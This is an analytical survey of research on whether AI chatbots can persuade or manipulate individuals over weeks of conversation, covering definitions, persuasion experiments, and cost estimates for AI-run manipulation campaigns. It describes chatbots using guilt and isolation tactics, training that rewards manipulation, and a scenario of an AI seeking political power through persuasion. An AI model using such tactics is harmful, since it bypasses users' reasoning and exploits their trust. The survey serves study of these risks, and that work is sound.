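# Can AI systems manipulate individuals over sustained interaction? Capability, incentives and evidence

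## What counts as manipulating a person, and who might do it with AI?

AI manipulation means changing what a person believes or does through an AI system, in a way that bypasses the person's reasoning. The worry is older than chatbots. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, traced it to advertisers and then to political campaigns, which could use the records people leave online to work out what each of them feared or wanted. Chatbots can also converse with a person and may keep a record of what the person said last week, and some people talk with the same chatbot every day.

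In one hypothetical case, a chatbot argues openly for a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The user knows which side it is on, and can check its reasons, argue back or close the window. In another, a chatbot talks every evening for six weeks with a man who lives alone. It brings up his quarrel with his sister, praises him for confiding in it, and sometimes suggests that other people don't really understand him. Its maker earns more the longer he keeps talking, and nobody has told him this.

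The lonely man is invented, but similar lines appear in real conversations. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues found chat logs in which a chatbot offered support and claimed that family or friends would not understand the user.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Both chatbots persuade, in the broad sense used in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Persuasion in this sense is any attempt to shape what a person believes or does, provided the person could, at least in theory, resist the attempt. It is rational persuasion when it works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.

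Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues call a chatbot's output manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what the user believes, prefers or does. It must do this by misrepresenting information or by exploiting biases and heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly. It must also be likely to damage the quality or independence of the user's decision. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind adopted this definition and made it measurable in experiments.

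Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate someone by saying only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to stop a friend from taking a flight and so tells the friend about real, recent plane crashes.

Coercion removes a person's options, typically by a threat, until only one sensible choice remains, but it doesn't interfere with their reasoning. Nudging changes the setting in which someone chooses, such as the default on a form, the order of a menu, or whether a surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. People have long disagreed about whether nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues would judge them by whether they are hidden and whether they correct a bias or exploit one, so a nutrition label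 isn't manipulative, but a cafeteria putting the salad at eye level probably is.

These distinctions are harder to apply to a real conversation than to define. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body. A chatbot can do the same within one reply, so it often makes more sense to identify the tactics used in a conversation than to label the whole conversation.

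### Must manipulation be hidden, or intended?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They argue that when people can see an influence, they can weigh it along with everything else. Once the lonely man knows that his chatbot's maker profits from the evenings he spends with it, he can take that into account.

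But much ordinary manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which are hard for the target to miss. Some philosophers answer that it is the aim that must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment. On their view, if the target sees through the tactic, the manipulator has tried to manipulate them but has not succeeded.

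The experience of one person interviewed by Hiniker and colleagues makes that reply hard to accept. This user's companion chatbot kept saying things like "Don't abandon me". The user noticed the tactic, disliked it and found it forced, but still felt bad about pressing the button that replaces a reply with a new one. This can count as manipulation under the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, which doesn't require secrecy. It can also count under the account that the philosopher Robert Noggle published in 2025, in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt, or a choice against one's own better judgement. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. That seems right for relationships that last for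 weeks, in which people may know quite well what a product is doing and keep using it.

Whether manipulation must be intentional is harder to settle. Noggle's early paper *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes this as an influencer-centered view, on which the influencer must act intentionally. Other philosophers set weaker conditions. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that the manipulator wants to get their way and is reckless about how they do it. Michael Klenk thinks it is enough that the manipulator doesn't care whether their method shows the target any real reasons.

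An algorithm that tests notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention longest may end up using tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a person had picked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible verdicts. Perhaps manipulation doesn't require intention, or perhaps it does and the algorithm manipulates no one. The algorithm might also manipulate only in a looser sense. On Klenk's view, it does manipulate, because nothing in the system is sensitive to whether users get good reasons. Another option is to blame the designers for taking too little care.

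Computer scientists have tried to define intention without making claims about minds. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They admit that nobody agrees on how to measure this. For lawyers, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead to the designer's intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the harm that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence.

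When a system's intentions are uncertain, the practical choice is to define manipulation by how the influence works, as El-Sayed and colleagues do. One can then call a reply manipulative without first settling whether it was intended. Intention still matters for working out who is responsible and what would stop the manipulation.

### Harm, and how researchers measure it

Manipulation can do harm in two places. Process harm is the damage to the person's reasoning itself, and on the view of Akbulut and colleagues it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm is whatever bad follows from the changed belief or action. Either can occur without the other. Honest, well-argued advice to eat better may tip someone into an eating disorder, which is a bad outcome from a clean process. (The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.)

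Not everyone agrees that manipulation is always harmful. Susser and colleagues hold that it threatens autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy must provide evidence of it.

Akbulut and colleagues pair each harm with a measurement. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change afterwards. In their experiments, instructing a model to manipulate raised the share of replies with such cues from 8.8% to 30.3%, but often didn't change more minds. Efficacy also counts every change of mind, whether a trick or a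 good argument caused it, so a high figure shows that people were persuaded but not whether they were manipulated.

To measure efficacy, researchers need to know what people would have thought without the attempt to influence them. A randomised controlled trial provides this comparison by assigning people to groups at random, so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the treatment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot, the second used one that quietly argued against their view of basic income for eight weeks, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

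Trials usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD and the covert arguments by 0.034 SD. One SD was roughly 1.4 points on the study's five-point scale, so the open conversation shifted the average answer by about half a point. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the share of people on the side the chatbot argued for rose by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 percentage point after the covert arguments.

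All these figures are averages over a group. An average can be close to zero even if a few people changed a lot, so it doesn't rule out a large effect on a particular person.

### Four ways it could happen

An aim can enter a chatbot at several points. Most chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to produce text by imitating enormous amounts of human writing. Carroll and colleagues point out that this writing includes novels and web pages with plenty of manipulation in them, so a model may pick up the tactics before anyone asks for them. Next, reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs, often using people's ratings, and makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Finally, the provider (the company that runs the system) or another business can give the model a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that comes before the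 user's first message.

*A criminal or a state uses AI against a target.* The AI is a tool for a human aim. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert review of AI risks, mentions that criminals increasingly use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and extortion. The review found little evidence so far that AI-generated content manipulates people at scale.

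*A provider can steer its own users* through the system prompt or training. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could shift the beliefs of millions of people, and they note that a real attempt could be subtler. A provider may also steer users to make money. One user told Hiniker and colleagues that arguments with a chatbot used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay".

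*Training can reward manipulation that nobody asked for.* The provider in that story may never have planned the arguments. If people give higher ratings to answers that sound authoritative, even when they are wrong, a model can learn to sound authoritative. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain why chatbots sound confident when they are mistaken. They describe a similar risk in systems that recommend videos. A system that learns to maximise viewing time might steer people into a long series, because viewers who have already spent hours on it tend to keep watching.

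*A system pursues an aim of its own.* Changing someone's mind is then a step in a plan that neither the provider nor the user chose. Manipulation can be useful for many goals, as it is in Diplomacy, a board game in which players win territory by making and breaking alliances. The line between such a plan and a learned habit is blurred, but Carroll and colleagues suggest testing whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence. If a user stopped responding to flattery, a model with only a habit of flattering would continue, while a model with a plan would try something else.

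These cases may look identical to users. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) observe in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that people may experience manipulation as personal, helpful advice, whether it comes from training or from a prompt. However, the cases need very different remedies, since catching a scammer does not fix a badly chosen training reward.

### What weeks of conversation add

Noggle remarked in 1996 that people especially manipulate their friends and loved ones. Closeness gives a manipulator material to use, and an AI system could get some of the same material through sustained interaction, meaning repeated conversations with one person over days, weeks or months.

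A long series of exchanges allows persuasion in steps so small that the user may not notice any of them, according to El-Sayed and colleagues. Some effects, such as dependence, take more than a single reply to develop. Trust may also grow over time, and it makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation. That is why Velez and colleagues had participants use their chatbot for four weeks before any covert argument began.

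Knowing the person also helps a manipulator. Fearmongering, for example, works better on somebody the manipulator knows to be anxious. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless; Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A company that wanted such information then had to infer it from posts and clicks, but people now tell chatbots directly how they feel.

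Sustained interaction also helps the target. Each conversation gives them another chance to notice a pattern, mention it to a friend or leave, and a chatbot that keeps returning to one subject unprompted risks losing its users.

To manipulate a person successfully, somebody or something must have the ability to change the person's mind, the opportunity to try, and a motive. The opportunity may not arise. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the people whose chatbot had covert instructions never had a conversation in which basic income came up. A machine's motive is an instruction or what Carroll and colleagues call an incentive, which exists when the behaviour would raise the system's reward during training. A system may have an incentive but have had too little data or training to act on it. The incentive also depends on ability, because a system that can barely influence people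 gains little by trying.

The possible manipulators differ in whether they have a motive and an opportunity. A scammer has a strong motive but must first get a stranger to engage. A provider already has the opportunity, because users return daily and tell it about their lives, but people disagree about whether it has a motive and whether the profit would be worth the risk of exposure. It is unclear whether an AI system would have any aim of its own to pursue by manipulating people.

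## Why might an AI system manipulate better than a human operator?

An AI system could manipulate people better than a human operator without being any cleverer. A person who carries on the conversation with the target themselves needs sleep and wages, forgets details and loses patience.

Writers on AI risk were making this argument in the days of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, before chatbots were good. They imagined chatbots with millions of daily users that a company could retrain to promote an ideology, and AI "coaches" that would read everything a target had written and tell a human what to say next. They reasoned that some ways of persuading people may work very well once somebody has refined them, but not at all before. No human has enough conversations to do this, but a system that takes part in millions might. They still expected progress to be slow and defences to improve too.

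In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) compared AI and human persuaders more systematically and listed AI's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### The argument, premise by premise

Some of the premises matter mostly for propaganda aimed at millions of people, so we should ask what each one adds to a campaign against a single person.

1. An AI system replies faster than a person can type. A propagandist can use speed to publish more. Against one person, speed lets the system answer while the target is still upset or curious, and leaves time to write several replies and send the most promising. Burtell and Woodside compare this to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the best speech.

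2. Each conversation costs little. A propagandist pays for a poster once and shows it to everyone. Somebody who talks with one target pays for every hour, so this has mostly made sense for targets who were rich, powerful or likely to give in. If conversation is cheap, it may be worth spending a month on someone with modest savings.

3. One system can hold many conversations at once. This does nothing directly to the individual target, but it means the manipulator can afford a lot of failures and can learn from them.

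4. The system can keep a complete record. Mass propaganda needs no memory of individuals. In a campaign against one person, a record lets the system return in week five to a worry from week one, and keep its own lies consistent. This advantage is fairly new: in 2023 Burtell and Woodside noted that Replika, a popular companion chatbot, had no long-term memory.

5. The system is always available. An advert arrives on the advertiser's schedule, but a lonely man can open a chatbot at three in the morning, straight after a row with his sister. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see them for months, whereas an AI system could check in as often as works best.

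6. The system doesn't lose patience. Human operators get bored or greedy and push too early. Burtell and Woodside suggest that AI might do better in long police interrogations, and with people whom others find exhausting. Those people may have few others to talk to, so a chatbot's influence could count for more.

7. The system can tailor its messages to the target. Propagandists choose a message for a group, while a chatbot can answer the objection that this person has just raised. How much it helps to add personal details is unclear. The studies that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites range from no effect to about three percentage points.

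8. The system's owner can learn from trials on many targets. A company can try two approaches on thousands of people, see which does better (this is called A/B testing) and use the winner on the next person. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) warns that somebody could combine such tests with profiles of individual users, so that the arguments keep improving at whatever the owner wants people to do.

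Much of this also applies to a well-run call centre. Shift workers can cover the whole day, share notes about a target and follow a script that their managers have tested on thousands of people. So it's fairer to compare an AI system with an organisation than with a single con artist, and that comparison depends heavily on price.

### What a month of conversation costs

Suppose a target sends an operator 50 messages a day for 30 days and gets a reply to each. That is about two sessions a day with Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose makers, according to Burtell and Woodside, counted an average of 23 turns per session. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with 100 tokens making roughly 75 English words. If the target's messages average 40 tokens and the replies average 60, the month totals 1,500 exchanges and 150,000 tokens, the length of a longish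 novel.

The prices and wages here are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes, so the 90,000 tokens in its replies cost $1.35.

Reading the conversation costs far more. In the simplest set-up, the software resends the whole conversation to the model for every reply. The model reads 40 tokens for the first reply and nearly 150,000 for the last, an average of about 75,000. Over 1,500 replies, it reads 112.5 million tokens, which costs $337.50.

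An operator could spend less by having the model keep 5,000 tokens of notes and read only those and the current day's messages. The model would then read about 7,500 tokens per reply on average, or 11.25 million over the month. Once a day, it would also read the notes and the day's messages (10,000 tokens) and write new notes (5,000 tokens). If it also planned each reply privately, using 2,000 tokens each time, it would write another three million tokens over the month.

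If the 50 exchanges take a human operator an hour a day and reviewing the notes takes ten minutes, one target takes 35 hours a month. An operator who chats with five targets at once spends 12 minutes a day chatting per target, plus ten minutes on each target's notes, which comes to 11 hours a month per target.

| Who carries on the conversation | Calculation | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|
| Human, one target at a time | 35 hours × $15 | $525 |
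| Human, five targets at a time | 11 hours × $15 | $165 |
| Human, five targets at a time, low wage | 11 hours × $3 | $33 |
| Model that rereads everything | 112.5 million tokens read × $3 per million, plus 0.09 million written × $15 per million | $339 |
| Model with notes | 11.55 million read × $3 per million, plus 0.24 million written × $15 per million | $38 |
| Model with notes and private planning | 11.55 million read × $3 per million, plus 3.24 million written × $15 per million | $83 |

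On these assumptions, AI is much cheaper than a well-paid operator but not clearly cheaper than a badly paid one handling several chats at once. Complete memory also makes the AI more expensive, since rereading everything costs about nine times as much as keeping notes, which leave things out.

Costs differ for an operator who rents hardware and runs an open model on it. Burtell and Woodside put the rent for a model the size of GPT-3 at under $20 an hour in 2023. At $20, an hour a day would cost $600 a month per target, which is more than any of the human operators above would cost. If a hundred conversations shared the machine, each would cost $6 a month. None of these figures includes the cost of finding the target or getting them to start talking.

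### What speed is worth

An AI system's speed gives it more time to prepare each message, but the target's attention is still limited. Suppose a man has an hour free in the evening to exchange messages. In the time a human operator would take to type one reply, the system can go through everything on file about him, draft twenty replies and compare them. But if it sends him ten times as much text, he'll probably skim it.

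Speed can still matter a great deal within a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI with coached expert debaters. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, according to Clark in *Import AI 462*. The AI seems to have been winning by fitting more information into the same conversation.

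Speed probably matters less over a month of conversations. A human operator who runs out of time can leave the other facts for the next conversation and has most of a day to plan it. An AI system that pretends to be human might even have to slow down to avoid suspicion.

### How far above human persuasion could a system get?

People who argue about this often use the word "superpersuasion", which roughly means persuasion well beyond what the best humans can manage. Some include blackmail, bribery and drugs, while others mean only talk, so they can disagree without noticing that they mean different things.

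The blog post *Levels of superpersuasion* ranks AI systems by how strongly they can influence people. The lowest level is a system that persuades worse than a reasonably good salesman. The next levels are an ordinary human, a charismatic leader and hypnotic influence, and the highest is control over anything the target's body can do. The author would be surprised if a system exceeded the power of a charismatic leader who could make a personal appeal to each of a great many people.

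The main reason to expect a limit to how well AI can manipulate people is that intelligence can't make up for having too few moves. A chess program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces. Similarly, a system that can only send text can't offer a job, a romance or a ride in a nice car, and a lot of human persuasion involves giving people things they want. It also has little influence over someone who decides to leave. A mother can get her son to send flowers partly because she'll be sad the next time they meet if he doesn't, but he can end a conversation with a chatbot by closing his laptop. Burtell and Woodside add that a system without a body has no body language or first-hand experience to help it earn trust.

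Sustained interaction weakens this argument. *Levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of a system with 500 words to make someone kill their grandmother, but the month of conversation in the cost example contains more than 100,000 words. A chatbot can also give people some of what they want, such as advice, praise and company at night. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents, which can act as well as talk, could order presents for a target or blackmail them.

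Another reason to expect a ceiling is that evolution has presumably selected humans for persuasion for a very long time, as it never did for algebra, so the best human persuaders may be close to the limit. But even the most gifted cult leader appeals only to some people. A system that could imitate many kinds of persuader and choose the right one for each target might outperform them all without inventing any new technique. This is speculative, since words that work for a large, frightening man may not work for a chatbot.

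### Are people too vigilant for this to work?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks people are much harder to influence than most of this discussion assumes. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, humans would have evolved to stop. In his view, people can safely take in so much only because they check it against what they already know, judge the arguments and ask whether they can trust the speaker, which he calls open vigilance. People still fall for quack medicine and make other mistakes, but *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, treats these as bugs in mechanisms that generally work.

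Evidence from politics supports him. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overstated the effect of AI on elections, partly because mass persuasion of any kind is difficult. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. So repeating a message for months is not enough on its own to persuade most people.

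But an advert can't answer an objection. Mercier says that what does change minds is repeated, meaningful discussion with someone the listener has no reason to distrust and can exchange arguments with, which is close to a description of a chatbot. He assumes that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each one. Mercier doubts that anyone could do this at scale, because people don't have much time. Lack of time is less of an obstacle for a person who already talks to a chatbot every evening.

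Singer would presumably persuade his readers with good arguments, though, and the same method may not work as well for a falsehood. Simon and Altay mention an experiment in which conversations with a language model greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but did not reduce belief in a true one. This supports the sceptics if the manipulator needs the target to believe something untrue, but less so if selected facts are enough.

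Vigilance may also not work on chatbots. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, points out that people look for reasons to doubt a speaker and tend to accept what they hear if they find none. A person usually needs knowledge to explain something fluently and some effort to be warm, and a salesperson visibly wants something. A chatbot produces fluency and warmth easily and earns no commission (though its maker may profit), so users may find nothing that puts them on guard. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis about systems meant to be helpful and leaves deliberate manipulation aside. He also notes that people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, so they might learn to discount a chatbot's warmth too.

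Vigilance about beliefs may not protect people from guilt or loneliness. One companion-chatbot user, for example, recognised "Don't abandon me" as a tactic but felt bad anyway. In a *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the site Traditions of Conflict, the reviewer agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but isn't persuaded that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

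Simon and Altay also doubt that a close relationship with a chatbot would make it much more persuasive. They accept that its tirelessness could help, but knew of no good evidence for this in 2025. Long-term romantic partners are about as close as people get, yet there is little evidence that they persuade each other to adopt new political views. Mostly they chose someone who already agreed with them. This is a good reason to doubt that a companion chatbot could turn a conservative into a socialist. It is weaker evidence about whether one could get someone to renew a subscription or put off calling his sister, since people rarely have such firm views about those things.

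### Learning what works on one person

It is hard to learn what works on a particular person. A target who writes "you're right" may have been persuaded, or may only want to end the conversation. The outcome the manipulator wants often happens once, outside the chat and weeks later, and nobody can repeat the same situation with a different message to see what made the difference.

Psychologists have found this gap between words and actions with much simpler techniques. Making an outrageous request first, so that the real one seems modest, gets more people to say yes but doesn't reliably get more of them to follow through. Flattery makes people like the flatterer but doesn't reliably make them do what the flatterer wants. Starting with a small request and working up explains only about 2–3% of the variation in whether people comply. One reviewer who considered these findings in relation to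 AI concluded that hyper-persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, and was more concerned about long-term influence and dependence.

The usual reply is that a system can start with whatever worked on similar people, so it doesn't have to learn everything from the target. *Levels of superpersuasion* expresses doubt that people differ enough for individual tailoring to do much better than sorting them into about 100 profiles. If that's right, knowing the target's life story adds little, but a manipulator could learn most of what it needs from other people with the same profile, without making mistakes on the target.

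The quality of feedback also depends on the aim. A company finds out at once whether a message kept someone in the app or sold them something, while someone trying to change a person's politics may never learn whether it worked. So the argument that an AI system could manipulate better by learning from feedback seems much stronger for commercial aims than for political ones.

### Other people's advice

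Targets also hear from other people, who may challenge what a manipulator tells them. Mercier argues that where several news sources compete, it is hard for one to get away with something really false, because the others will call it out. The others can do that only because they can read what it published. Nobody else reads a private chat, so a friend can object only if the target mentions it.

A single friend who disagrees might be enough to weaken a chatbot's influence. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people went along with a group's wrong answer about a third of the time when the group was unanimous, but only 5–10% of the time when one other person dissented. A chatbot isn't a group, and Burtell and Woodside consider it an open question whether people conform to an AI system in private. Still, if a chatbot convinces someone that his family wouldn't understand, he may stop telling them what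 it says, and then they can't disagree.

### Finding the people who can be moved

Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns the average person, but some manipulators need to persuade only a few people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, supposed that most people ignore dubious investment advice online, but that the one in 20 who is persuaded can get into a lot of trouble. If one in 20 also gave in to a month of conversation at $38 per person, each success would cost about $760, or less if the manipulator soon dropped the people who were unlikely to give in.

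The 2026 essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies the same reasoning to an AI system that wants political power. It argues that because some humans have taken over countries, a system only slightly more persuasive than they were might do so too, even if society notices manipulation and pushes back, as a friend of the author believes. The system could back several ambitious people at once, put more effort into those making progress and wait years for a crisis. But it would first have to reach these people, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that login and identity checks on digital platforms may keep a persuasive AI away from its targets.

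Being able to hold many conversations doesn't help a manipulator who has already chosen the target. If one person in 20 can be persuaded, the chance of success with somebody picked in advance is about one in 20. To expect better odds, the manipulator would need some reason to think that this target was unusually receptive. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies are, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create.

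A person's circumstances can also make them receptive to manipulation. *Levels of superpersuasion* discusses Rasputin, a healer who gained great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia. They believed he could heal their son's haemophilia, and the Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated. His influence may have come more from these circumstances than from any general gift for persuasion. It ended when other people noticed it and murdered him, but the family of someone who confides in a chatbot may not know that the chatbot is influencing them.

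## How well do AI systems persuade and manipulate in one conversation?

In a single text conversation, AI systems are now better at persuading strangers than the champion debaters and professional fundraisers researchers have tested them against. It's less clear how well they manipulate, because few experiments can separate the effect of a trick from the effect of a good argument.

### AI against human experts

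*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who held 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the extra change in ratings compared with that group.

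The researchers went to some trouble to find good human opponents:

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice in the tournament, which had 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
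| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | Another eight hours of paid research, eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers had each held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, and they earned £140 an hour for taking part. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

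None of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points less than the AI's. Among participants who had opposed a proposal beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

After coaching, the debaters gained only about one point, which could easily be chance, although they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. The coaching let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had changed minds, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations.

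The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. That ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5p and 11.6p, but the AI's lead of about 15p is more certain.

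The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers to donations. But people part easily with a pound they have just earned by filling in a survey, so it doesn't show that an AI could talk them out of their savings. Nor did the experiment require the AI to manipulate anyone, since the researchers had instructed it to explain what donations achieve, which is a fairly legitimate form of persuasion.

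### Why the AI won

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and began almost instantly, while a coached debater took 110 seconds to write 59 words. To test how much speed and length mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. The estimated difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. Without these limits, the AI did 4.2 points better.

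So the AI doesn't seem to have won by understanding people better. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each, but it lowered their ratings of how well the AI understood them by only about seven.

The researchers think persuasiveness depends mainly on the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for this number, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between an AI and a human.

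One possible reason that more claims persuade people is that each adds a little to the case. Another is that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. A third is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The first two would be ordinary persuasion, but the third would be much closer to manipulation because it exploits a mental shortcut. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

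Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

The chat's rules may have exaggerated the AI's lead. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A scam worker with prepared messages would face neither restriction and could presumably deliver claims much faster than these debaters did.

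### What makes a model more persuasive

Several of the same researchers had already studied what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computing power gained about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI may not have been trying to make it more persuasive.

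The researchers then trained for persuasion directly, using about 56,000 conversations to build a separate model that predicted how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This resembles the team of speechwriters that Burtell and Woodside had imagined. The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift that freely available models produced without it, and it made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

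Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight prompts. The most persuasive one told the model to supply facts and evidence, and had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Overall, training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%.

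The more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate overall, but the share for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was given the prompt about facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start, but that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

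The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model that has to produce a lot of facts runs out of good ones. An operator who only asked for a persuasive chatbot could therefore mislead people without planning to.

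### Newer models, and an argument about facts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Its first experiment compared chatbots with an ordinary campaign advert. Some participants watched a real 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents, while others discussed the subject with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

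The chatbots moved 13.6% of people against a minimum wage increase. The advert did not appear on screen because of a fault, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking a figure from an earlier experiment and adjusting it for differences between the participants.

People spent much longer with the chatbots than with the video advert. A typical conversation had seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted a minute at most. The advert may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention. Campaigns can also show adverts to people who never asked for them, whereas a conversation needs someone willing to reply.

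In the second experiment, chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The order was the same on both issues, although the margins of error overlap in the combined results.

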